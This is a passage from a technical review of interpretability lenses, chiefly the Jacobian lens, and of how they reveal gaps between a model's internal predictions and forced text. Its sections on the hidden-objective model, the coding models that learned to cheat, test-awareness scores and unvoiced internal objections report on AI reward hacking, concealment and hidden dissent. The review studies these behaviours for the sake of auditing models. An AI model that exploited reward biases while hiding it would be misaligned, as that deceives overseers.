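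After subtracting the variance that the same number of random directions explains, this component accounts for less than 10% of the variance in the activations. A J-lens readout therefore describes only a small part of what the network represents at any point.

Several of the 25 vectors may also be near-synonyms, so together they may represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. When the model read a list of unrelated words, the readout at any comma contained only about six of the words read so far, counting all workspace layers together. With a list of animals, the readout was full of animal names, including some that had not yet appeared in the list. When the list switched to colours, a single colour word displaced most of the animals.

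### Swapping one concept for another

To test whether the model uses what the lens shows, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged one concept for another inside the network. They took the J-lens vectors of both tokens as the columns of a matrix $V$ and computed how much of each the model's vector $h$ contained, $c = V^{+} h$, where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$. They then swapped the two amounts and left everything else in the vector unchanged:

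$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + V\big(\text{swap}(c) - c\big)$$

When researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it, "Soccer" appeared in the lens readout just before the answer. After they replaced "Soccer" with "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". They repeated this with 14 categories, using replacements that had not been among the model's ten most likely answers. In 88% of trials, the replacement moved into the top five answers.

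Gurnee and colleagues tested whether these swaps would work equally well in any direction that represents the concept. They built concept vectors without the lens by recording the model's vector just before it answered "Tell me about" some concept, then subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. They split each concept vector into its J-space component, which held only 6–7% of the variance, and the remainder. Swapping with the J-space component brought the replacement into the top five in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder at the same strength. The remainder's effect disappeared when they prevented it from changing the J-lens directions in later layers.

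The lens selects these directions for their effect on output tokens, which partly guarantees that they control what the model says. A more demanding test is whether they also represent concepts that the model uses without saying them. In the question about the animal that spins webs, swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 such two-step questions, swapping the concept produced the matching answer in 70% of cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

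Exchanging "spider" for "ant" took effect about 17% earlier than exchanging "8" for "6", which suggests that the model used the intermediate concept to compute the answer. If the "spider" swap were changing the answer directly, because the "spider" direction contained some "8", both swaps should start to work at the same depth.

Other computations do not depend on these directions. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one. The model then said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it went on in fluent Spanish. "Spanish" had been in the readout in all of these cases.

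After a prefill, a model continues a given text. The result with the Spanish passage means that a concept can appear in the readout during such a continuation without affecting the words the model writes. A model can also use information that does not appear in the readout. When the model continued text with lines of a fixed width, it broke its lines at about the right place, though no number appeared in the readout. Numbers appeared only when a question required the model to know the length of a line.

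### Comparison with the other lenses

Gurnee and colleagues found that the J-lens recovered unspoken intermediate concepts more reliably than either of the other lenses in all six sets of prompts. Its lead over the logit lens was small for two-step questions and word associations, and large for the other four sets, which included rhymes, arithmetic and misspelled words. For the question whose answer was "red", the J-lens showed "color" in the early workspace layers, then "Mars", then "red".

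The J-lens also did better when researchers intervened on the model. On two-step questions, removing the J-lens direction for the intermediate concept changed the output about twice as much as removing the corresponding logit-lens or tuned-lens direction. Swaps along J-lens directions changed the model's answer more often in all three sizes of Claude.

The lenses rank in the opposite order when predicting the model's next token. The tuned lens is best at every depth, as expected, and the J-lens is worse than even the logit lens at most depths. A word in a J-lens readout is therefore not necessarily the model's provisional prediction for the next token.

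Gurnee and colleagues concede that the logit lens captures much of the same structure, though somewhat less reliably, and call it very useful in practice. Its main weakness is in the early workspace layers, roughly 38 to 58, where it misses concepts that the J-lens already detects. From about layer 62, the two lenses' readouts become increasingly similar, while the tuned lens's readouts differ from both until the last few layers. For an experiment on forced text, the logit lens may therefore be adequate in the upper half of a model, but failing to find a concept with it in lower layers is weak evidence that the concept is absent.

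### A model with a hidden objective

The two lenses gave clearly different results in one case. Marks and colleagues had trained a model to believe that its reward models (programs that scored its answers during training) had certain biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. The model learned to exploit these biases and to hide that it was doing so. Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens at the start of the model's responses to ordinary prompts, including "What is 17 times 23?" and a request for a banana bread recipe.

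"Reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 tokens in all three kinds of prompt tested: unrelated questions, requests that touched on one of the biases, and questions about the model itself. Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the hidden objective. The logit lens showed neither word at the same positions in the trained model.

The researchers knew which words to look for; an auditor who didn't would have had to notice them among more ordinary ones such as "ai", "chat" and "assistant". Nanda was still very impressed, because it had originally taken many researchers some time to uncover this objective. But he cautions that narrow training like this can make a model represent its training topic all the time, which would make the trained objective easier to find than one that arose naturally. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), which applies both lenses to models with deliberately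 trained quirks, likewise concludes that the interpretability of such models depends strongly on the training method.

### Replication on an open model

Together with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, Nanda built a J-lens for the open-weight model Qwen 3.6 27B from only 25 sequences of 128 tokens. They were working from an advance draft that Anthropic had shared with them. Nanda says they replicated the core claims, but the results varied considerably:

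- Swapping the item the model had in mind had a weak but positive effect on what it reported.
- Telling the model to hold a concept in mind while it did something else worked moderately well.
- The middle layers formed two or three overlapping bands, with less distinct boundaries than in Claude.
- The tests with other languages and misspelled words replicated.
- The tests with rhymes and arithmetic failed. Nanda thinks this could be due to experimenter error or to a less capable model.

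On two-step questions, swapping the intermediate concept worked, but swapping the final answer always worked better. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and used pairs such as France and Paris, whose directions may be related. If so, swapping "France" could affect "Paris" directly, and the Qwen result doesn't show that the model used an intermediate step. The evidence that models use such steps therefore comes mainly from work on Claude by the people who developed the lens.

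Nanda expects the J-lens to miss some concepts and to produce many false positives, either because the method is noisy or because people misread the results. He would use it to form hypotheses about a model's behaviour, and other methods to confirm them. He also expects its errors to matter more when researchers use it to change a model than when they only use it to read one, because removing a slightly wrong direction leaves some of the concept in place.

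Building the lens takes fairly little data and compute. Gurnee and colleagues report that a lens built from ten prompts beat both other lenses, and that more prompts brought only modest gains. Nanda reports that building one from four prompts for a much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, took about an hour on eight GPUs.

### Variants of the lens

The lens used for Claude Sonnet 4.5 differs slightly from the definition above. Gurnee and colleagues measured effects on the second-to-last layer because including the last one sometimes made the readouts noisier. They also tried holding the attention pattern fixed, so that a small change could alter what information moves between positions but not how much each position attends to others. This made interventions somewhat more effective. Results were similar across the versions they tested.

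The lens also has to suit the model. The website Neuronpedia hosts J-lenses for several open models, but its Gemma lens was computed on the base version. *Silent Dissent* (2026) therefore computed a new one for the post-trained version from 100 Wikipedia sequences and kept the base lens as a second check. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) studied models that run the same layers several times. Measuring effects on the last state gave useless readouts, so the researchers chose earlier targets. Interventions along the resulting lens directions changed the models' answers in the predicted ways, which is further causal evidence for the lens from outside Anthropic.

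Two other variants change how the Jacobian is averaged. The Jacobian differs between prompts and positions, which a single matrix per layer can't capture. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* sorts the vectors at each layer into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each cluster, and combines the eight matrices with weights. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) found that most of the Jacobian's total size comes from relatively few pairs of positions. It proposes keeping only the pairs that contribute most and, in a separate version, leaving out each position's effect on itself to try to separate lasting concepts from predictions of the next few words. With forced text, that could help separate what the passage makes likely next from anything else the model represents.

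The lens also has some theoretical support. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) tested it on a Bayes filter, a procedure that infers hidden states from a series of observations, and on transformers. The lens picked out separate components that corresponded to the hidden states, though it was given no information about them.

### Concepts longer than one token

A concept can appear by name in a J-lens readout only if it has its own token. "Blackmail" appears as the fragment "black", "photosynthesis" as "phot", and "prompt injection" as two separate words that the reader has to combine. Vocabularies also differ between models. Qwen's includes single tokens for Chinese phrases such as "what does this mean", which Nanda and his colleagues found in readouts on ambiguous sentences. When they suppressed the corresponding directions, the model recognized puns and wordplay less often.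 Nanda calls these results preliminary, but they suggest that the lens could miss similar concepts in a model with an English-language vocabulary.

Gurnee and colleagues propose a "template lens" for longer words. For each of about 12,700 common words, Claude writes short passages that stop just before the word would appear. The word's direction is the average of the model's vectors at those points, adjusted for what all the words have in common. Using these directions to replace "Tchaikovsky" with "Beethoven" changed the model's answer about the nationality of *Swan Lake*'s composer from Russian to German. The lens handled words of one to four tokens about equally well, but it sometimes skipped ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does.

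A list of words also does not show how the concepts relate to each other, such as which of "spider", "legs" and "eight" the model is attributing to which. If "indie" and "better" both appeared while a model was praising blockbusters, the list would not show whether the model represented indie games as better or worse than blockbusters.

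## Three kinds of divergence between internal prediction and forced words

When someone forces words on a model, its internal predictions can differ from those words in three ways. First, the model may have given the forced token a low probability, which means the token has high surprisal. Second, there may be a layer disagreement later in the text, where an intermediate layer favours one next word and the final layer favours another. Third, a readout may contain unspoken content, meaning a word that is not a candidate for the next token, such as "wrong" in the middle of a plain factual sentence. Each kind needs its own measure and baseline.

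### An invented example

Suppose a researcher forces the token "Rome" after "The capital of France is". A few sentences later, the phrase "the capital of France is" appears again, and this time the model supplies the next token itself. The numbers in this table are invented, and "other" covers the rest of the vocabulary.

| Position of the readout | Layer | Readout |
|---|---|---|
| "is", before the forced "Rome" | final | Paris 0.90, Rome 0.02, other 0.08 |
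| the forced "Rome" | middle | "wrong" ranks first |
| "is", when the phrase returns | middle | Paris 0.6, Rome 0.2, other 0.2 |
| "is", when the phrase returns | final | Paris 0.2, Rome 0.7, other 0.1 |

When the phrase appears again, the model will most likely write "Rome". Someone who reads only the text will see only the same mistake made twice.

### How unlikely the forced token was

Surprisal depends only on the model's output probabilities, so measuring it requires no lens. For "Rome" it is −ln 0.02, or about 3.9 nats, compared with 0.1 nats for "Paris".

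A forced token can have a surprisal of 3.9 nats even when the model favours no other token. After "My favourite city is", a model might give fifty cities a probability of 0.02 each, so "Rome" would again have a surprisal of 3.9 nats, although no other city would be more likely. The token's rank distinguishes this case from one where the model favours another token. So does the entropy of the prediction, which is the average surprisal of the tokens the model would sample itself. With fifty equally likely cities, the entropy is also 3.9 nats, so "Rome" is no more surprising than a token the model would sample. In the France example, the entropy is only about 0.4 nats if the remaining 0.08 belongs to a single token, and the surprisal of "Rome" exceeds it by 3.5 nats.

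If a forced word consists of several tokens, its surprisal is the sum of the tokens' surprisals. The later tokens of a long name are usually almost certain given the first, so a per-token average makes the word look more expected than it was. Averaging over a whole passage has the same problem. In a forced paragraph praising blockbuster games, only one or two words may reflect a choice the model would not have made, while the rest is ordinary prose.

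Surprisal also rises for reasons unrelated to content. A model that normally answers in full sentences may give a low probability to the one-word answer "Paris". A good baseline for a forced passage is therefore a passage of the same style and length that argues for what the model would have said unforced.

### Disagreement between layers

When the phrase returns, the middle layer favours "Paris" and the final layer "Rome". The KL divergence of the lens's readout from the final output measures how far apart they are:

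$$D_{KL}(p_{\text{final}} \,\|\, p_{\text{lens}}) = 0.2 \ln\frac{0.2}{0.6} + 0.7 \ln\frac{0.7}{0.2} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.2} \approx 0.59 \text{ nats}$$

The calculation treats all other tokens as one, so the divergence over the full vocabulary would be at least as large. *From Words to Amino Acids* computes this divergence at every layer, along with a simpler measure, the overlap between the top few tokens of the readout and those of the final output.

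The divergence does not show whether any words changed places, or which ones. Suppose the middle layer gave Rome 0.35, Paris 0.15 and other 0.5, and the final layer gave Rome 0.9, Paris 0.05 and other 0.05. The divergence would be 0.68 nats, more than in the earlier example, although "Rome" leads in both layers and the final layer only gives it a higher probability. Researchers should therefore also report the layer at which the leading token changes and the odds between the two words. In the earlier example, the odds go from 3 to 1 for "Paris" in the middle layer to 3.5 to 1 for "Rome" in the final layer.

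The logit lens can locate such a change quite precisely. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) studies models that count the characters in a word, and looks for where they suppress the correct answer. It applies the logit lens twice in every layer, once before the attention part and once before the feed-forward network. This can show which of the two parts suppressed the answer.

But layers disagree in ordinary text too. *PatchLens* (2026) points out that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10. This is how the network normally arrives at a prediction, and the lens adds its own errors. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens's average readout at most layers was already 4 to 5 bits from the model's average output. The average divergence at single positions must be at least that large, because averaging the distributions first cannot move them further apart. The 0.59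 nats in the example are 0.85 bits, which would be too small to be informative with that lens on that model.

The natural baseline is the same text with "Paris" in place of the forced "Rome", read with the same lens at the same layer and position. If the middle layer gives "Paris" a probability of 0.6 in both texts, but the final layer gives it 0.95 in the baseline, the forced word has left the intermediate prediction unchanged and altered what the last layers do with it. If the middle layer also gives "Paris" 0.95 in the baseline, the forced word has already weakened the prediction by that layer.

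*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) makes a paired comparison of this sort without forcing any tokens. Its prompts suggest a particular word, and in one version an added instruction forbids the model to use it. The paper uses the logit lens to estimate the word's probability at each of 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. Up to layer 21, the probability was close to zero in every condition. Without the instruction, it then rose in almost the same way whether or not the model would obey once the instruction was added, provided the prompts suggested the word equally strongly. With the instruction, the probability peaked around layer 25 and then fell when the model obeyed, but kept rising when it failed.

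Because the curves without the instruction were so similar, the prompts alone do not explain this split. The instruction also had little effect in the worst cases. For the prompts that suggested the word most strongly and on which the model failed, the final probability was 0.94 without the instruction and 0.86 with it. A reader could not tell from the 0.86 alone how much, if at all, the instruction had lowered the probability.

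The measured disagreement also depends on the lens. The tuned lens tends to understate it, while the J-lens diverges greatly from the output even when nothing unusual is happening.

### Words that are not predictions

At the forced "Rome", the top word in the middle layer's readout is "wrong", although the next token will probably be a full stop. Neither surprisal nor a comparison of "Paris" with "Rome" would reveal this. One can track the rank of "wrong", or add up the readout's probabilities for a chosen set of words such as "wrong", "false" and "incorrect". A total of 4% would be notable only if the same words got much less, say 0.1%, after a forced "Paris".

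In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues used this measure on answers that went against the model's preferences. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between two states of the world, for instance better animal welfare or lower food costs, and forced it to begin its answer with the option it had not preferred. Immediately after "Option A" or "Option B", they measured how much of the J-lens probability fell on "BUT" and other words of conflict. They did the same in three control conditions:

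- They forced the option that the model preferred.
- They forced a choice that made no sense for some third person, such as a campaigner against high living costs who opts to raise food costs.
- They forced a factual error, such as the wrong capital city.

"False", "despite" and "although" were common after the dispreferred option, but they were also common in the controls that used factual errors or the third person's odd choice. Only the capitalized "BUT" was much stronger when the forced option violated the model's own preference. If the preferred option had been the only control, all four words would have looked like signs of a violated preference. Similarly, "wrong" after "The capital of France is Rome" may reflect only an error in the text, not the model's own position.

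A researcher can also compare the chosen words with unrelated ones. To detect whether Claude Opus 4.6 represented a situation as a test, Gurnee and colleagues took the average J-lens log-probability of the two words "fictional" and "simulation" and subtracted the average for a hundred control words, such as "recipe" and "guitar":

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{w \,\in\, \text{chosen}} \ln p_{\text{lens}}(w) \;-\; \frac{1}{100}\sum_{c \,\in\, \text{control}} \ln p_{\text{lens}}(c)$$

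They averaged this over the workspace layers. The subtraction removes anything that raises or lowers all these words together, but scores in conversations and coding sessions from real use still centred near 1 rather than 0. The highest-scoring tests were two to three units above that. A score of 1 on forced text would therefore be unremarkable, even though it means the two words are on average e times as likely as the control words. The researchers also note that "fictional" might appear simply because a conversation is about works of fiction.

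A word can appear in the readout simply because it is in the text. Gurnee and colleagues had models copy a sentence while concentrating on a concept. The concept reached the top of the readout almost as often when the prompt only named it, without any instruction about it. So if "wrong" occurs anywhere in the prompt or the prefill, its appearance in a readout is only weak evidence of an objection.

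It's also important to choose which words to look for before reading the lens output. The top 25 tokens at ten layers and fifty positions make 12,500 entries, and someone who searches them for signs of disagreement will probably find a few. A word counts as unspoken content only if it was not a likely next word. After "The capital of France is Rome, which is", the word "wrong" would be an ordinary prediction of a correction. "But" can likewise follow "Option A" in a normal sentence. The model's final output at the same position shows how likely a word was to come next.

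### Reading one position too late

The prediction that a forced token overrides is found one position before that token. Lens readouts usually appear as a grid with the input tokens along one side. If "Rome" is forced after "is", the column labelled "is" shows what the model would have said instead, and the column labelled "Rome" shows its prediction for the token after "Rome". A common mistake is to look for the overridden prediction in the "Rome" column, because it is labelled with the forced token.

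This mistake can hide a divergence completely. In the column labelled "Rome", the final layer might show a full stop, a comma and "and", but not "Paris". Someone who took this for the prediction that preceded "Rome" would conclude that the model had given "Paris" little or no probability, when it had given "Paris" a probability of 0.90.

The logit lens can make matters worse on models such as BLOOM, where its top token is often the input token. The column labelled "Rome" would show "Rome" at many layers because the lens is repeating the input, and a reader could mistake this for a sign that the model had expected the forced word.

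Papers also number positions differently. Belrose and colleagues define the readout for position t as a prediction from the tokens before t, and *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) also assigns the number t to the vector that predicts token t. Other papers number a vector by the token the model has just read, so the vector at t predicts token t+1. "Rome" is the sixth word in the example, so "the readout at position 6" can mean the prediction of "Rome" or of the token after it, depending on the paper.

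A model's reaction to a forced token such as "Rome" can appear only in the vectors at that token or later. This is why Gurnee and colleagues looked for "BUT" after the forced option.

Even forcing a common word such as "I" can change a readout. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave ordinary coding requests to models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, and counted words such as "fake" and "secretly" in the J-lens readouts. They took readouts at the colon before the response, at a forced "I" that began it, and over the first twenty tokens that the model wrote freely. The count was highest at the forced "I". They suggest that the cheating may have become tied to the model's representation of itself, which the word "I" would activate. A fair comparison between two models or two prompts therefore has to use the same token at the same position.

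### Each kind on its own

A token can have high surprisal when nothing else is unusual. A model that samples from its full distribution will itself write a token of probability 0.02 about one time in fifty. If the sentence is "My favourite city is Rome", every later layer may predict words about Rome, and the readouts may contain no objection.

Layers can disagree even when the model chooses every token itself. In the experiment with forbidden words, on prompts where the model obeyed, the forbidden word's probability rose until about layer 25, but the model ultimately predicted another word. The forbidden word was a plausible next token, so the disagreement was between competing predictions for the same position and didn't reveal unspoken content.

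Unspoken content can appear in a lens readout while the model writes exactly what one would expect. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence without thinking about a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The model copied the sentence perfectly every time, but "damn" reached the top five of the J-lens readout somewhere in the sentence in 82% of trials. This never happened when the model was told to think about the concept, and it happened in only 30% of trials when the base model was given the original instruction. The researchers tentatively interpret "damn" as a reaction to failing at the task, but acknowledge that the instruction itself could have caused it. In either case, "damn" was not an alternative prediction for the next word of the sentence.

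The KL divergence cannot distinguish this last case from a layer disagreement because it can be large in both. A readout with "damn" on top is far from a final output that predicts the next word of the copied sentence, and a readout of "Paris" is also far from a final output of "Rome". To distinguish the cases, one has to check whether the words in the readout fit the position. Suppose a model forced to praise blockbusters reaches "so the games I would choose are" and a middle layer ranks "indie" first. The word fits there, so the layers disagree about the next word. If "indie" appears in the readout halfway through a sentence about film-sized budgets, it is unspoken content, which the model may or may not use later.

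## What lenses show when a model continues words it would not have chosen

A few-shot prompt gives a language model several solved examples of a task, then a new case to solve. If someone fills in wrong answers to the examples, each wrong answer is a forced token, since a model reading plain text could have supplied its own answer there. The model chooses its own answer to the new case, just as it chooses its own words when the phrase returns in the invented example about Rome.

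In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) read models layer by layer on prompts like this. They conjectured that a model given wrong examples represents the right answer internally but imitates the wrong ones. Their models are several generations old, so the numbers are now of historical interest, but the details of the experiment are still useful because it combines lens readouts with interventions on the network.

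### Examples with false labels

The researchers used fourteen datasets of short texts that a model has to classify, for example by sentiment, by topic or by whether they contain hate speech. In each prompt, they reassigned the labels by a fixed rule. If there were two labels, they swapped them, so positive film reviews in the examples were labelled "negative" and vice versa. They tested eleven models with 410 million to 20 billion parameters, three of them trained to follow instructions, and gave most of the models up to 40 examples.

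With 40 examples, GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, was 28 percentage points less accurate after false labels than after correct ones. The drop was 15 points with random labels and 12 points when half the labels were false. To test whether the model was copying the false pattern or was just confused, Halawi and colleagues took tasks with more than two labels and counted how often it chose the particular wrong label that the rule assigned. It did so about twice as often with 40 examples as with none, which means that it was copying the pattern.

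They then applied the logit lens at the position where the model had to give its own label, and scored each layer's readout as if it were the model's answer. The score compares only the labels with each other. With two labels, a layer counts as right when it gives the correct label a higher probability than that label's median across the dataset, which corrects for a general bias towards one label. A layer can therefore count as right even if neither label is near the top of the full ranking.

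In the early layers, the readouts were about equally accurate after correct and false examples. Then their accuracies diverged, at nearly the same depth in almost every dataset. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, this happened between layers 13 and 14 for all but two datasets, and in Llama 2 7B between layers 13 and 17. After that, accuracy tended to rise after correct examples and fall after false ones. GPT-J's readout at layer 16 was more accurate than its final output on all but one dataset, and Llama 2 7B's readout at layer 19 was more accurate on all fourteen. Halawi and colleagues call this "overthinking", a term from earlier work on networks that give better answers when stopped early.

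The table shows average accuracy over the fourteen datasets for three of the models. "Cut off" gives the logit-lens readout at the given layer, which amounts to removing the later layers. The standard errors are about 1.5 percentage points.

| Model | False labels, full model | False labels, cut off | Correct labels, full model | Correct labels, cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL (after layer 30) | 42.0% | 44.6% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
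| GPT-J (after layer 16) | 37.4% | 47.7% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| GPT-NeoX (after layer 32) | 45.2% | 46.1% | 61.7% | 62.2% |

Only GPT-J gains much from stopping early. For GPT-NeoX, the gain is smaller than the standard error. Halawi and colleagues report that stopping early beat using all the layers in all eleven models, but if one picks the layer after seeing the scores, some layer will tend to score higher by chance.

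At layer 16, GPT-J was already 16 points less accurate after false labels than after correct ones, which is more than half of the final gap. The false labels therefore affected the readout in the middle layers too, not only in the last ones.

### The attention heads that copy the labels

Halawi and colleagues removed the late layers' attention and feed-forward networks separately to find out which lowers accuracy. Removing the late attention raised GPT-J's accuracy after false labels from 37.4% to 47.6%, about as much as removing the late layers entirely. Removing the late feed-forward networks raised it only to 38.0%. Since only attention moves information between positions, this fits the idea that the late layers fetch the false labels from the examples.

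The attention part of a layer consists of several heads, units that work in parallel and each have their own way of choosing which earlier positions to read from. Halawi and colleagues looked for heads that, when the model reaches the new case, attend to the labels of earlier examples of the same class. They gave each head h a score:

$$\text{PM}^h = \sum_{i:\, c(x_i) = c(x)} a_i^h \;-\; \frac{1}{m-1} \sum_{i:\, c(x_i) \neq c(x)} a_i^h$$

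Here $a_i^h$ is head h's attention to the label of example i, c(x) is the true class of text x, and m is the number of labels. If the classes are equally common, a head that spreads its attention evenly over all the labels scores zero. For a new positive review, a head scores highly if it attends mostly to the labels of earlier positive reviews.

The scores were low in the early layers and rose at about the depth where the accuracy curves separated. Halawi and colleagues set the outputs of the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, about 1% of the total, to zero. This narrowed the accuracy gap between correct and false labels by 39% on average, with only a small loss of accuracy after correct labels. Cutting off everything after layer 16 narrows the average gap by about 42%, so these five heads may account for most of that effect. Removing five random heads made little difference. The researchers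 had chosen the heads using a toy task, sorting words into plants, sports and animals, but removing them also reduced copying on the fourteen real datasets.

Halawi and colleagues also applied the logit lens to each head's output alone. The five heads favoured the false label over the correct one by 6.5 logits on average, compared with −0.04 for random sets of five. Because the lens rescales each output before converting it to logits, this figure is better evidence of which label the heads promote than of how strongly they promote it in the running model. The researchers call these heads false induction heads, after the "induction heads" that continue a repeated pattern in a text.

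The result was less consistent when only half of the examples had false labels. The average reduction in the gap fell to 15%, and removing the heads widened the gap in two of the datasets. The method may partly explain this. Setting a head's output to zero puts the network in an unusual state if that output is normally far from zero, so the researchers suggest using the head's average output instead.

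### What the right answer in the middle layers could mean

This is a layer disagreement, and it's tempting to describe it as a model that knows the truth and then suppresses it.

Halawi and colleagues tested whether the model merely learns a new naming scheme, treating the labels as arbitrary. For film reviews, they replaced the labels "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B". After false examples, intermediate readouts were more accurate than chance with the real words but not with the letters, so the ordinary meaning of the labels matters in the middle of the network.

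But the model could also compute the right answer as a step towards the wrong one. The false induction heads need the information that the new review is positive before they can copy the label that earlier positive reviews carried. If the network stores this information in the direction it also uses for the word "positive", the logit lens will rank "positive" above "negative", even if "positive" was never a candidate for the answer. The test with letters also fits this explanation, because "A" doesn't name a class of reviews.

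Swapping "positive" and "negative" in the middle layers would help decide between the explanations. When a positive review follows false examples, the middle layers favour "positive" but the model finally answers "negative". One could replace "positive" with "negative" in those layers before the copying heads act. If the two words are competing answers, the model should become more likely to say "negative". If the middle layers are only working out the class of the review, the heads should now copy the label that the negative reviews carried, and the model should say "positive".

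Even with correct examples, stopping at the depth where the curves separate improved accuracy on most datasets. Some of the accuracy lost in the late layers therefore does not come from imitating errors.

Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiment with the tuned lens on BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models, for which the logit lens gives poor readouts. On a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy after false examples peaked at around 0.40 to 0.45 in an early layer and fell to chance by the last. A correct label in an intermediate layer is stronger evidence of a competing answer here than in a logit-lens readout, because the tuned lens is trained towards the model's final answer. However, they trained the lens on ordinary text, where descriptions of something positive tend to precede words like "positive". The lens might therefore convert information about the class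 into its usual label, which would again make an intermediate step look like a competing answer.

The three instruction-trained models showed the same pattern as the others, but they are very different from current chat assistants. Their prompts also had no assistant turn, so the false labels were not presented as the model's own answers.

### A forced choice against the model's preference

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* comes closer to that situation in the experiment described earlier, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to begin with the option it had not preferred and "BUT" rose in its J-lens readout. "BUT" was much weaker in the base model on the same text. Other conflict words, such as "false" and "despite", appeared in both models after the controls with factual errors and other people's implausible choices.

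The model's next words did not match the readout. In 88% of cases, it argued for the option it had not preferred. In 11%, it ended its turn, and in the one remaining case it backtracked, but only to say that it had no preferences. If that case is the missing 1%, there were about a hundred trials. After factual errors and other people's implausible choices, the model argued for the forced statement only 3% of the time and nearly always corrected itself or stopped.

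The model openly objected to false statements but not to choices that went against its own preference, even though "BUT" was strongest in the readout after those choices. Gurnee and colleagues call this an internal objection that the model does not voice. Someone who read only the answers would see the model argue for an option as usual, and might take that as evidence that it prefers the option.

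"BUT" is probably unspoken content in most of these cases, though ruling out a disagreement between layers would require checking the final layer's probability for the word.

"BUT" may have a more ordinary source, a concession the model will write later, since the J-lens includes effects on later positions. An essay for lower food costs can still concede that animals will suffer. The comparison with the preferred option makes this explanation less likely, because an essay for that option could contain a concession too. But a model may concede more when it argues for the option it prefers less. Counting the concessions in the two sets of answers would test whether it does.

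The model probably also assigned the forced choice a lower probability than its preferred one. Low probability alone does not seem to explain the stronger "BUT", because a wrong capital city should also have a low probability, and "BUT" was much weaker there. Still, forced choices with the same probability in each condition would make a fairer comparison.

### Whether "BUT" does anything

Gurnee and colleagues read the vectors in this experiment without changing them, so the experiment does not show whether "BUT" affects the answer. One could remove the J-lens direction for "BUT" just after "Option A" and see whether the model argues for the forced option more often or ends its turn less often. Strengthening the direction might make the model switch away from the forced option. If neither intervention changed the answers, "BUT" could be a by-product of reading an unexpected choice.

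Another of their experiments shows that such tests can work, and that a word can serve a function even if the model never says it. They gave Claude 63 descriptions that implied something without naming it. For example, a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower implies France. They asked the model either to name the country or to name a country the description was not about. Then they removed the J-lens direction for the implied word.

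After the direction for the implied country was removed in the early workspace layers (38 to 54), the model could still name that country. But when asked for a different country, it wrongly named the implied one about five times as often as before. Removing the direction for another word of the same category had a much smaller effect. In the late workspace layers (75 to 92), removing the direction for "France" made the model less likely to say "France", whether it was asked for the implied country or a different one.

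In this task, the model needs the early representation of "France" to avoid saying it, so a word can appear in the readout because the model is using it to suppress an output. "BUT" might likewise help the model stick to the forced position, or it might push the model away from that position without succeeding. Removing "BUT" would have opposite effects in these two cases, but a readout alone can't distinguish them.

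### Reactions to text the model only reads

Words of disagreement in a readout can also be about a user's statements. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude two versions of a message in which a user says they took Tylenol and all their pain is gone. The dose was a normal 1,000 mg in one version and a dangerous 8,000 mg in the other. At the word "is" in "all my pain is gone", the J-lens showed "safely", "safe" and "maximum" for the normal dose, and "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" for the overdose. On the base model, it showed "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses.

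The researchers then looked for such reactions in small sets of similar messages: nine in which users mentioned a bereavement while asking for practical help, and ten in which they described something hazardous without noticing the danger. In the post-trained model, words such as "grief" or "toxic" were typically at or near the top of the readouts before the user's message ended. In the base model, they mostly appeared there only during the answer, although the two models wrote similar answers.

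After post-training, then, the model prepares the assistant's reaction while it is still reading. This could also produce "BUT" when the model reads a choice it would argue against, no matter who made it. The third-person control doesn't rule this out, because the people in it chose against their own interests, not against Claude's preferences. A better control would put the sentence choosing Option A in the user's message. If "BUT" were equally strong there, it would be a reaction to the content of the choice, but if it were much stronger in the assistant's turn, the model would be treating the forced words as its own.

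In the commentary by Dehaene and colleagues, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long discuss whether the result is evidence of states that feel good or bad. They find it striking, but point out that the readout consists of words, and that thinking of something as bad need not itself feel bad. They add that such a state may require a point of view from which something is bad for the model. Whether the objection amounts to a belief is a separate question. Whether "BUT" depends on who made the choice would matter for both questions.

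### Roleplay and drifting characters

Gurnee and colleagues also looked for reactions to much longer stretches of text that Claude would not have written. They gave Sonnet 4.5 twelve conversations, each roughly one to eight thousand tokens long, in which the assistant gradually drifts away from Claude's usual character. A different model, a base model, had written these conversations, including the assistant's turns. In another condition, a system prompt told the model to play one of 40 characters, such as a cynic, a demon, a parent or a poet. In a comparison condition, the system prompt only identified the assistant as Claude.

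At the word "Assistant", which marks the start of the assistant's turn, the J-lens often placed "disclaimer" and "fictional" among the top ten words in both the drifting conversations and the roleplay. Words were ranked by their median position across the workspace layers. Neither word appeared in the comparison condition, and neither ever ranked highly in the base model on the same conversations. "Disclaimer" occurred in none of the conversations and "fiction" only rarely, so the model was not repeating its input.

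"Disclaimer" and "fictional" appear in the readout before the new turn begins, when the next token is part of the chat template, so neither is the word the model is about to output. Gurnee and colleagues interpret them as a sign that the model represents itself as playing someone other than Claude and expects its reply to differ from what it would normally say.

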